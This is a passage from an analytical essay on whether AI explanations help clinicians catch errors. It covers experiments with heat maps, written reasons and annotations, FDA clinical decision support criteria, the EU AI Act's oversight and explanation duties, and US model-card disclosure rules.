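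Participants may not have understood what the colours meant, or may have assumed that the model had found something in the bones that they couldn't see. Training could correct the first problem more easily than the second, but the experiment doesn't show which was more common. The heat maps were a poor safeguard, but they did no harm, since participants who had them did slightly better with both kinds of model.

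### Where intensive care doctors look

Explanations can't protect doctors who don't look at them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite, using glasses that recorded where they looked. In each scenario, the doctor examined a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis, read the chart and prescribed the next hour's doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses recommended by an AI system, with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The AI system was fictional, so the researchers could make some of its recommendations dangerous.

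Nagendran and colleagues found that doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 times when it was safe. For a single explanation, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could be due to chance. They found no sign that doctors relied on the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Doctors looked at the explanations about a quarter more often and at the whole screen a little over a third more often. Those increases are not very different, and the researchers say they had too few doctors to detect a difference. They also showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe advice for a given patient, so even a doctor who studied them closely could not have used them to tell which advice was dangerous.

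The doctors mostly rejected unsafe vasopressor doses, probably because they knew what doses are normal. On average, their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe advice by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute and from the safe advice by 0.04. For fluid, their final prescriptions were about as far from the safe advice as from the unsafe advice. This result is harder to interpret because the doctors had disagreed widely about fluid before they saw any advice.

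### Skin images, doctors and the public

Xu and colleagues' study, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, is the largest direct comparison of different explanations. Lay people and primary care doctors did different tasks.

The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. They all received the AI's answer and its confidence. Some received nothing else, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or written reasons. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten of the 12. Participants answered 69.7 percent correctly without AI and 75.8 percent with it. The table shows the change in percentage points:

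| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that increased the benefit of the AI's right answers also increased the harm from its wrong ones. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when to. Written reasons gave the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. Compared with no explanation, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58 percent of the time.

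Lay people trusted written reasons even when dermatologists had judged them low quality. Xu and colleagues suggest that prose is easier to absorb than a heat map, and that a phrase such as "irregular border" can change how someone sees an ambiguous edge. They acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious text might have persuaded fewer people.

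The 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Their first choice was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and AI raised that by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with no explanation and 17.7 with written reasons, although the difference could be due to chance.

Wrong AI answers barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT report, Xu says that "a bad explanation gets caught" because clinicians compare the AI's answer with what they already know and suspect.

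But these doctors started at only 11.5 percent accuracy, so they couldn't fall by 21 points, as the lay people did. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis still scores zero. The result is therefore compatible with doctors copying many of the AI's mistakes.

A comparison with 320 medical students gives better evidence for the effect of expertise, because the students and doctors did the same task. A larger share of students than doctors gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The difference was modest, but it fits the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions most often.

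Written reasons did improve how well the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. This could help even if accuracy stays the same, since a doctor who knows a diagnosis is doubtful can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The most encouraging large study had clinicians look for bleeding on brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) tested 50 radiologists and 75 other participants, who were doctors from other specialties or medical trainees. The Lancet Digital Health has since published the results. Each participant read the same 50 head scans in three sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. The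 AI was correct on 80 percent of the scans.

Yesil (2026) reports in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. At that rate, a reader who would otherwise get 80 percent of these scans right would get about 88 percent right. The benefit was greatest on difficult scans that showed a bleed. Readers were also more confident.

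This figure doesn't show how much the annotations added to the AI's answer, and it leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong. Gaube and colleagues report that annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice. That makes sense, because a mark shows the reader where to look for a bleed that is easy to miss. But when the software misses a bleed, it has nothing to mark, so annotations are unlikely to help with that error.

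In this study, rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did, partly because the AI was right on 40 of the 50 scans. A reader who rejected 15 percent of the correct advice would make six errors, while one who accepted 40 percent of the wrong advice would make four. Under-reliance can therefore do more harm even among readers who are quite bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, and its share of the harm will tend to grow as the AI improves. The balance would be different for a tool that is often wrong, such as a sepsis alert with a low positive predictive value.

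#### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Language models can also write reasons that help specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

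Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons for a diagnosis were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 percent of the time whether or not they saw its reasoning. This doesn't really support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors.

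Part of the gain probably came from better advice. Asking a language model to reason in steps often improves its answers, and here GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases with step-by-step reasons and 75 percent with the plain diagnosis. The gain remained after statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when the comparison included only cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases in which the advice could have made a large difference.

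The list of five diagnoses was surprisingly unhelpful, given that doctors are trained to consider alternatives. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list still chose that diagnosis between 63 and 80 percent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named possibilities can look like a complete set, so radiologists may stop considering diagnoses that aren't listed.

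#### Small gains and no gains

Two studies of melanoma diagnosis tested explanations modelled on dermatologists' own reasoning and got different results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the AI's answers raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent, but explanations added no significant improvement. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with the AI's answers alone and 82.7 percent when they also saw explanations. Although the average rose, 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did the same.

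The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of the studies it examined, about 16 percent, to have a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time working alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's answer, and 88.5 percent with the answer and a heat map, so most of the improvement came from the answer.

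General information about a tool may help about as much as an explanation of its advice on a particular case. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave 121 participants an AI's advice with either a feature list, example cases or figures on the AI's overall performance. All three groups detected 60 to 62 percent of infections. No group received the advice alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of this information mattered.

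### Deciding first, pausing and stating uncertainty

If explanations seldom make people check the AI's answer, a tool could require them to think before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several of these "cognitive forcing" designs. Depending on the design, participants had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least.

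*MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) cites this experiment as if the participants were clinicians, when they were online workers choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The result is a good reason to test forced pauses in hospitals, but it doesn't show how a tired doctor would respond after many such pauses in a week.

Pauses also take time. Nurses using COMPOSER each received roughly two alerts a month, so a 30-second wait per alert would take each nurse about a minute a month. A radiologist would lose 50 minutes daily on 100 scans. Pauses are therefore much more practical for rare, serious decisions than for routine ones.

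Across both of their groups, Xu and colleagues had half of the participants make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer and showed the other half the answer first. Seeing the AI's answer first generally increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. Among doctors, the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, for those given written reasons. The researchers call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians decide first.

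The evidence is less clear than that. The increase among lay people was not significant after statistical adjustment. Once everyone had seen the same information, final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both lay people and doctors. Xu and colleagues report that participants who saw the AI first did worse when it was wrong, so they presumably did somewhat better when it was right.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice could easily make under-reliance worse, since people tend to defend a diagnosis once they have made it. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals made their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, which then improved their accuracy by only 2 points. Ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. No group saw the advice first, so the order may not be the cause. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions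 improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and did little if they came later.

Deciding first is therefore most useful when the AI often makes mistakes that doctors could spot unaided. If the AI is much better than the doctors, deciding first may mostly lead them to defend their own mistakes.

Karraz and Shahin also point out that a pause before an alert can't help if the software misses the disease and no alert appears. In their hypothetical example, a chest X-ray tool misses 5 percent of lung nodules and makes radiologists record their own opinion only when it has flagged something. Radiologists may then take an unflagged X-ray as reassurance and look at it less carefully. This is a good objection to pauses that only alerts trigger, but it doesn't apply to a radiologist who reads every X-ray before seeing any AI output. A nurse can't do the same for sepsis, because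 nobody can independently assess every patient each time the software updates its score.

#### Leaving uncertain cases to the doctor

Software can also show how uncertain it is. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared how well doctors and an AI model recognised acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, on chest X-rays. The model was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and doctors were more accurate when the model was unsure. Letting the model read each X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to a doctor gave the best results, better than either the doctors or the model alone.

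This approach uses uncertainty to decide who makes the diagnosis, rather than showing the doctor a percentage to weigh. The radiologists in Agarwal's study weighed such percentages badly. If a doctor has to see every case, the traffic-light rating in the second trial by Qazi and colleagues is probably a better option, since it directs attention to doubtful advice.

Neither approach works against mistakes that are stated confidently. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about such mistakes. A consultant surgeon pointed out that a junior doctor's mistake usually leaves signs, such as a hesitant voice or a missing examination. A language model can make the same mistake in perfect prose, without any of those signs.

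### What clinicians ask for

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about alerts and explanations. Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, brief and optional. Ten asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate, rather than fixed facts such as the length of stay. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses included, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

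In Rahman and colleagues' study, clinicians valued explanations more for complex decisions than for routine ones, and expected junior staff to need them most. Some cared much more about whether the alert was right than about the explanation. A senior nurse, after describing how an explanation might appear on the screen, added, "well even do you want the explanation?" The researchers conclude that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a tool, and less once they have seen it perform well.

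The participants were also fairly relaxed about the two methods giving different reasons for the same alert, saying they would examine the patient anyway. But the researchers showed them only correct alerts, and a nurse at the bedside doesn't know whether an alert is correct. Contradictory explanations of a false alarm might be more troubling, and perhaps more useful.

Twelve of the 14 said that they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. This is often reasonable, but it could lead them to check least when they and the software have made the same mistake. Explanations that challenge a clinician's thinking may be less popular but more useful.

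As with displays for operators, clinicians' ratings are a poor guide to what helps them. The doctors in the eye-tracking experiment rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their rating of each type was unrelated to how much they looked at it. Spitzer's radiologists found all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, although the radiologists' accuracy differed considerably from one kind to another. In the brain-scan study, however, people rated annotated advice more useful than the bare answer, and the annotations do seem to have helped.

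Preferences still matter because staff may refuse to use a tool that annoys them, and only they can say whether an alert comes when they can act on it. A hospital could reasonably let them choose the layout and timing of alerts, then plant errors to test whether the explanations improve their decisions.

### Expertise, task and time pressure

The people who most want explanations are often the easiest to mislead. Rahman's participants thought junior staff needed explanations most, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study suggesting that emergency and internal medicine doctors may benefit especially from AI advice on X-rays. Beginners have more to learn from good advice, but they also have less knowledge to help them reject bad advice. In the skin study, lay people who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8 percent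 before seeing its answers, compared with 72.5 percent for the others.

Expertise doesn't guarantee protection either. The clinicians in Jabbour's study treated hospital patients, yet they still followed models that relied on the wrong part of the X-ray. They may have understood pneumonia well but known very little about heat maps. Knowledge of the disease helps most when the explanation is about the disease, as with a mark on a suspected bleed or a sign the doctor can look for on the skin.

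The task probably matters at least as much. A radiologist can check for a bleed that is already on the scan, but nobody can tell by looking at a patient whether sepsis will begin in four hours. A feature list lets the nurse confirm the patient's temperature, but that does little to show whether the forecast is right. Almost all of the experiments above used images, so they provide much better evidence about annotated scans than about explained alerts, which are what most nurses receive.

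The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the main experiments compared rushed clinicians with unrushed ones. In the brain-scan study, annotated advice did not significantly shorten reading time even when it was correct, so readers seem to have used any time they saved to check the annotations. Spitzer's step-by-step reasons averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the longer text adds about half a minute per case. A radiologist studying a rare tumour can spare that time, but an emergency nurse whose patient's blood pressure is falling probably can't, and may read only the first line.

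## Legal duties to explain a recommendation to the clinician

In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if it gives clinicians the time and information to review its advice. A nurse who has time to read only one line can't review the reasons for an alert, so the software that issued it may not qualify.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including a lot of software. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), a webinar transcript, FDA says Congress did this because it regarded these products as low-risk and FDA was already choosing not to enforce its rules against many of them.

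Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if clinicians can review the basis for its advice. This condition isn't quite a duty to explain, because a developer who doesn't want to explain the advice can sell the software as a device instead, though FDA often has to clear or approve it first.

### The four US criteria

To avoid device regulation, software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026). The examples in the table are FDA's, and some fail more than one criterion.

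| Criterion | What the software must do | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments, sensors and similar equipment | Highlights abnormalities on a scan |
| 2 | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines | Looks for low blood sugar in readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
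| 3 | Support or give recommendations to a health professional | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient to use at home |
| 4 | Enable the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on it | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which variables mattered |

The first two criteria concern the data. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings is a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. Software that analyses scans or photographs of skin is also a device, however well it explains its recommendations. Almost all experiments on explanations for clinicians used images, so researchers know much less about explanations from the software this exemption covers, which mostly uses patient records.

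Under the third criterion, FDA treats a ranked list of treatments as a recommendation, but it normally treats a single specific treatment as a directive, which means the software fails the criterion. However, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

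None of the criteria depends on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do. FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer. The exemption relies on the oncologist to catch errors, including those that could kill the patient. But Congress excluded software that meets the legal test for the highest-risk class of device, and it allowed the health secretary to remove the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

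### What the clinician must be able to review

FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. It applies them to software that lists treatment options for patients with end-stage kidney disease, based on clinical guidelines:

| Information | In the kidney example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | The decision is not urgent, and the users have the time and training to understand the guidelines |
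| Inputs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be | Diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details, with data quality requirements |
| How the developers built and validated the algorithm, in plain language | A description of the algorithm and the names of the guidelines, which describe the studies behind them |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected data | How the patient matches the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and whether any expected information was missing |

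Only the last kind has to appear with each recommendation. Developers can put the rest in the labelling, which includes manuals, and it stays the same for every patient. Most of what FDA asks for is therefore documentation about the system as a whole, although the exemption sounds like a rule about giving reasons for each case.

These recommendations don't bind developers, who may enable independent review in another way. FDA also advises them to avoid information overload by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information" and making further detail available as appropriate. For the kidney software, the first screen might show the treatments and the criteria the patient meets, with a link to the full guideline.

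Some of FDA's examples, however, seem to demand more detail. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails the fourth criterion partly because it doesn't give doctors the full reports of the studies it relies on. Few doctors would read several study reports before prescribing an antidepressant. Software can be both brief and complete if it shows only what most doctors need and links to the reports, but then most doctors will decide without reading them.

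### A treatment list and a 24-hour warning

FDA's view is that time-critical software cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The kidney software meets it partly because nobody has to choose a treatment within minutes.

Whether FDA enforces its device rules for risk-prediction software can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. FDA does not intend to enforce those rules for software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device, even though both versions could use the same data and give the doctor the same list of reasons.

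FDA makes the same distinction for other tools. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain can be exempt from device rules, but software for acute back pain after an injury can't. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device, so a sepsis alert would not be exempt even if it listed its reasons, as COMPOSER did for nurses in San Diego.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another firm, interprets the rule as covering recommendations that need a response within about 24 hours. But FDA's example concerns how soon the event might happen, not how soon the doctor must decide. A doctor warned of a heart attack 20 hours away might have plenty of time to read a page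 of reasons.

Clinicians can also be rushed when the patient isn't in immediate danger. Drug interaction warnings, which FDA lists among the functions that can fall outside device regulation, typically interrupt a prescriber who is trying to finish an order. FDA's reasoning about lack of time could apply to these warnings too.

A clinician can also review some of the information before the moment of decision. A nurse can learn in training how many sepsis cases a tool catches and how many of its alarms are true, so at the bedside she needs only the facts about the patient. FDA's argument is therefore stronger for explanations of individual cases than for the documentation that makes up most of its list.

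Regulating sepsis alarms still seems right, but the reason is that someone has to examine how a tool performs across many patients, and a regulator can require the developer to show this. Doctors who reviewed the reasons for alerts from Epic's first sepsis model could not have learned from them how many cases it missed, because it raised no alert in those cases.

### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA published drafts of its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It issued a revision on 6 January 2026, then replaced that revision on 29 January to remove some leftover wording about time-critical decisions. The table compares the current text with the 2022 version.

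| Subject | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails criterion 3 | FDA won't enforce device rules for some, such as longer-term cardiovascular risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| How the software works | Summarise its logic or methods | Summarise the general approach, in detail that suits the user |
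| Information overload | No specific advice | Put the most relevant information first |

The change on time-critical tools responds to a legal objection. After the 2022 version appeared, BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reported regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's complaint that FDA had added a test Congress never wrote. The statute doesn't mention urgency, but it does require that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation, which takes time. FDA's position is therefore easier to defend under the fourth criterion than under the third, where urgency doesn't change whether something is advice, though Covington notes that the practical result is the same.

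In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses much more often when they saw a list of five than when they saw only one. FDA had argued against single recommendations in 2022 on the grounds that people are more likely to accept one answer than to choose uncritically from a list. The experiment suggests otherwise, so FDA may have given up little protection by relaxing the rule. However, this was one experiment on difficult scans, and choosing from a list of treatments may be different.

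FDA continues to cite automation bias, including commission and omission errors, and argues that it increases in urgent situations. Cooley complains that the agency supports this with a single 2004 conference paper on aerospace systems. There is far better evidence for automation bias in general, including several experiments with doctors. The claim about urgency is less well supported, since none of the main experiments on explanations compared rushed clinicians with unrushed ones. People check automation less when they have other tasks, but a doctor with one urgent patient may not have other tasks.

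### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, medical software remains subject to device regulation even if it explains its recommendations well. The AI Act of 2024 adds a duty of human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical AI product is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The high-risk class includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

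Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is behaving unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output;
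- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require reasons for every output. It mentions tools for interpreting outputs only as an example of what the overseer might use. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* likewise concludes that the AI Act ensures users get relevant information and documentation without requiring explanation methods. A developer might therefore comply by telling nurses what a risk score of 40 means and how often it is right, without listing the factors behind it.

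Article 14 also has no exception for urgent decisions. A sepsis alarm in Europe will need both an outside assessment and a design that lets the nurse oversee it, whereas in the US, an alarm that leaves no time for review is classed as a medical device.

Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Such a duty could have helped Melissa Beebe, the California nurse who doubted a sepsis prompt but believed she could face discipline for overriding it. FDA's fourth criterion would give a nurse in her position the information to disagree with the prompt, but not the authority to override it.

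### When the European duties apply

No hospital or developer has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council postponed this to 2 August 2028 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, signed on 8 July 2026. The regulation also postponed the date for high-risk uses that the AI Act lists separately in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards developers need were late.

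Many existing tools will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a company first sells a sepsis tool in the EU in June 2028, neither the company nor a private hospital that buys the same unchanged model in 2031 would have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this may cover many public hospitals.

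The duty could also become narrower. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements, including those in Article 14, because existing product law already gives equal or better protection. The 2026 regulation removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements but left medical devices subject to them, and it did not change the wording of Article 14.

Hospitals already have one duty under Article 4, which since February 2025 has required organisations that use AI to address their staff's "AI literacy". The 2026 regulation weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

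### The patient's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the right to an explanation to people affected by a decision, not to those who oversee the system. A person can demand an explanation if an organisation used the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they think the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

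The right under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, and pricing health insurance. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, and is not listed in Annex III. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI reading of a scan would therefore usually have no claim to this right.

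The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, which took effect on the AI Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the article's right to an explanation probably has little practical force before then.

EU data protection law gives people a separate right to information about automated decisions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a long dispute over whether this is a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a credit-scoring case that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. That right applies to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it rarely helps a patient whose doctor made the final choice.

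A patient reads an explanation after the decision, perhaps with a lawyer, to learn whether there are grounds to object, whereas a nurse needs it to find an error before it does harm. A three-page letter could serve the patient well but be useless to the nurse at the bedside.

### Whether clinicians use the reasons they get

FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 both concern what clinicians are able to do, and neither requires evidence that clinicians actually review the advice. FDA comes closest by suggesting that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

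In the Sydney hospital that Westbrook and colleagues studied, nurses almost never made the independent double-checks of medicines that policy required, and the second nurse had usually heard details from the first. A doctor who sees a recommendation together with its reasons is in the same position as the second nurse, so a hospital pharmacist would probably call the doctor's review a primed check, although American law calls it independent.

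The clearest warning comes from an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which heat maps showing clinicians the basis for a biased model's advice did little to make them reject that advice.

The explanation in FDA's kidney example is more likely to help. Fok and Weld found that explanations helped when people could use them to verify the answer. If the software recommends a treatment because a blood result is below a guideline's limit, the doctor can check both numbers in a few seconds. The notice about missing data is also useful, but it covers only the data the software expected, so it would not have mentioned a dialysis catheter that nobody had recorded.

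The chemotherapy ranking is much harder to check, because an oncologist has to judge whether the studies behind it suit the patient. If six studies take ten minutes each, a full review takes an hour per patient, so most oncologists will probably read the summary or trust the ranking instead. Yet FDA treats both tools as open to independent review. We don't know whether doctors review either one, because the experiments didn't test exempt software in ordinary use.

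Article 14's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias also looks weak. Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about the bias did not reduce their omission errors, and the AI-trained physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues still did worse when some of ChatGPT's advice was wrong. Letting trainees see the system fail has worked somewhat better, and a hospital could do that under Article 14.

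In both regimes, the parts about the tool's limits are more useful for preventing omission errors. A nurse who knows that a sepsis model often misses patients with weakened immune systems can watch those patients more closely without waiting for an alert.

### Validation or reasons

Some researchers think the law should put much less weight on explanations. The best-known case for this view is *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021). It argues that current explanation methods can't justify trusting a model's output for an individual patient, and that thorough validation across varied groups of patients is a better safeguard.

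They argue that most explanations only approximate what the model did, and that the clinician cannot tell when the approximation is poor. Even an accurate explanation has to be interpreted. A heat map may show that part of a lung influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia, but not whether the model responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or some oddity of the image. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to whatever they would have looked for, which makes them more confident without good reason.

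Validation tests whether the advice is right, which matters most. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues still think developers and auditors can use explanations to look for faults across many cases, as with the mortality model that relied on a priest's visit.

Later experiments have mostly supported their argument about heat maps. The argument applies less well to marks that show where a suspected bleed is, like those on the head scans in the 2024 study by Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, or to guideline criteria that a doctor can check. These explanations concern the patient, so the clinician doesn't have to guess what the model was doing.

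The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug's molecule is the same in every hospital, but Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds in different health systems to catch the same share of cases. Software therefore needs validation where hospitals use it, and again after updates. Even then, validation measures average performance, which can hide errors in small groups. A tool that is right for 90 percent of patients overall might be right for only half of the few on dialysis. Information about the individual case can help, even if it doesn't explain the recommendation. Nurses using COMPOSER saw an "indeterminate" label when a patient was too unlike the training data for the model to judge.

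Defenders of explanation reply that doctors are accountable for their decisions. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* raises the question of how doctors can take responsibility for decisions based on models they don't fully understand. It also presents the opposing argument that doctors rely on MRI scanners and laboratory tests without understanding their inner workings, and can't always explain their own intuitions about whom to admit to intensive care.

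I think the opposing case is stronger on this point.

A doctor can responsibly rely on a laboratory test if they know how accurate it is, when it tends to fail and what else to check. For software, good validation shows how accurate it is and when it tends to fail. The reasons for a recommendation matter more when a doctor follows the software's advice to depart from normal practice, because the doctor then has to justify that choice to the patient and perhaps to a court. The software's general accuracy is a poor justification for an unusual treatment.

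The other reply is based on the right to contest a decision. A patient who believes a triage tool wrongly gave them low priority gains little from hearing that it performs well on average, because they are claiming to be an exception. The best argument for something like Article 86 is that validation can't show whether the patient is right.

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, argue that patients need information about how the system uses their data, its possible biases, its performance, and how the work is divided between the software and the health professionals. Patients may therefore not need a heat map or a list of weighted factors. A hospital could prepare much of this information in advance because it is the same for every patient, but the data the software used are specific to each patient. If a laboratory result in the record belongs to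 someone else, the patient has strong grounds for challenging the decision, but can discover the error only if the hospital discloses which results the software used.

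## Legal duties to document the system, and who reads the documents

A hospital can tell patients and nurses how well a tool works only if it knows, and it often depends on the developer for that information. Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health records software to disclose this information about predictive tools. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026, partly because the government believes clinicians rarely read the documents.

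The certification scheme belongs to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services. Developers join voluntarily, but nearly all general hospitals use certified software, according to a February letter to the department from the California Department of Justice (2026). ONC can therefore influence most American hospitals without regulating them directly.

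### The 31 source attributes

ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule in December 2023 and gave developers until the end of 2024 to comply. For each predictive tool they supplied, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes", or facts about how the tool was built, tested and maintained. People often call the resulting document a model card and compare it to a nutrition label. The attributes fall into nine groups, shown here with invented entries for a sepsis predictor.

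| Group and number of attributes | Possible entry for a sepsis predictor | How many the developer could mark as unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | A score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis within four hours; the developer paid for the work | None |
| Purpose (4) | Helps emergency nurses decide which adults to assess first | None |
| Uses to avoid (2) | Not for children; often misses patients with weakened immune systems | None |
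| Development and inputs (4) | Training data from adults at three city hospitals; uses age but not race | None |
| Fairness process (2) | The developer compared missed cases by age, sex and race | None |
| External validation (4) | A university tested the tool at two rural hospitals | 4 |
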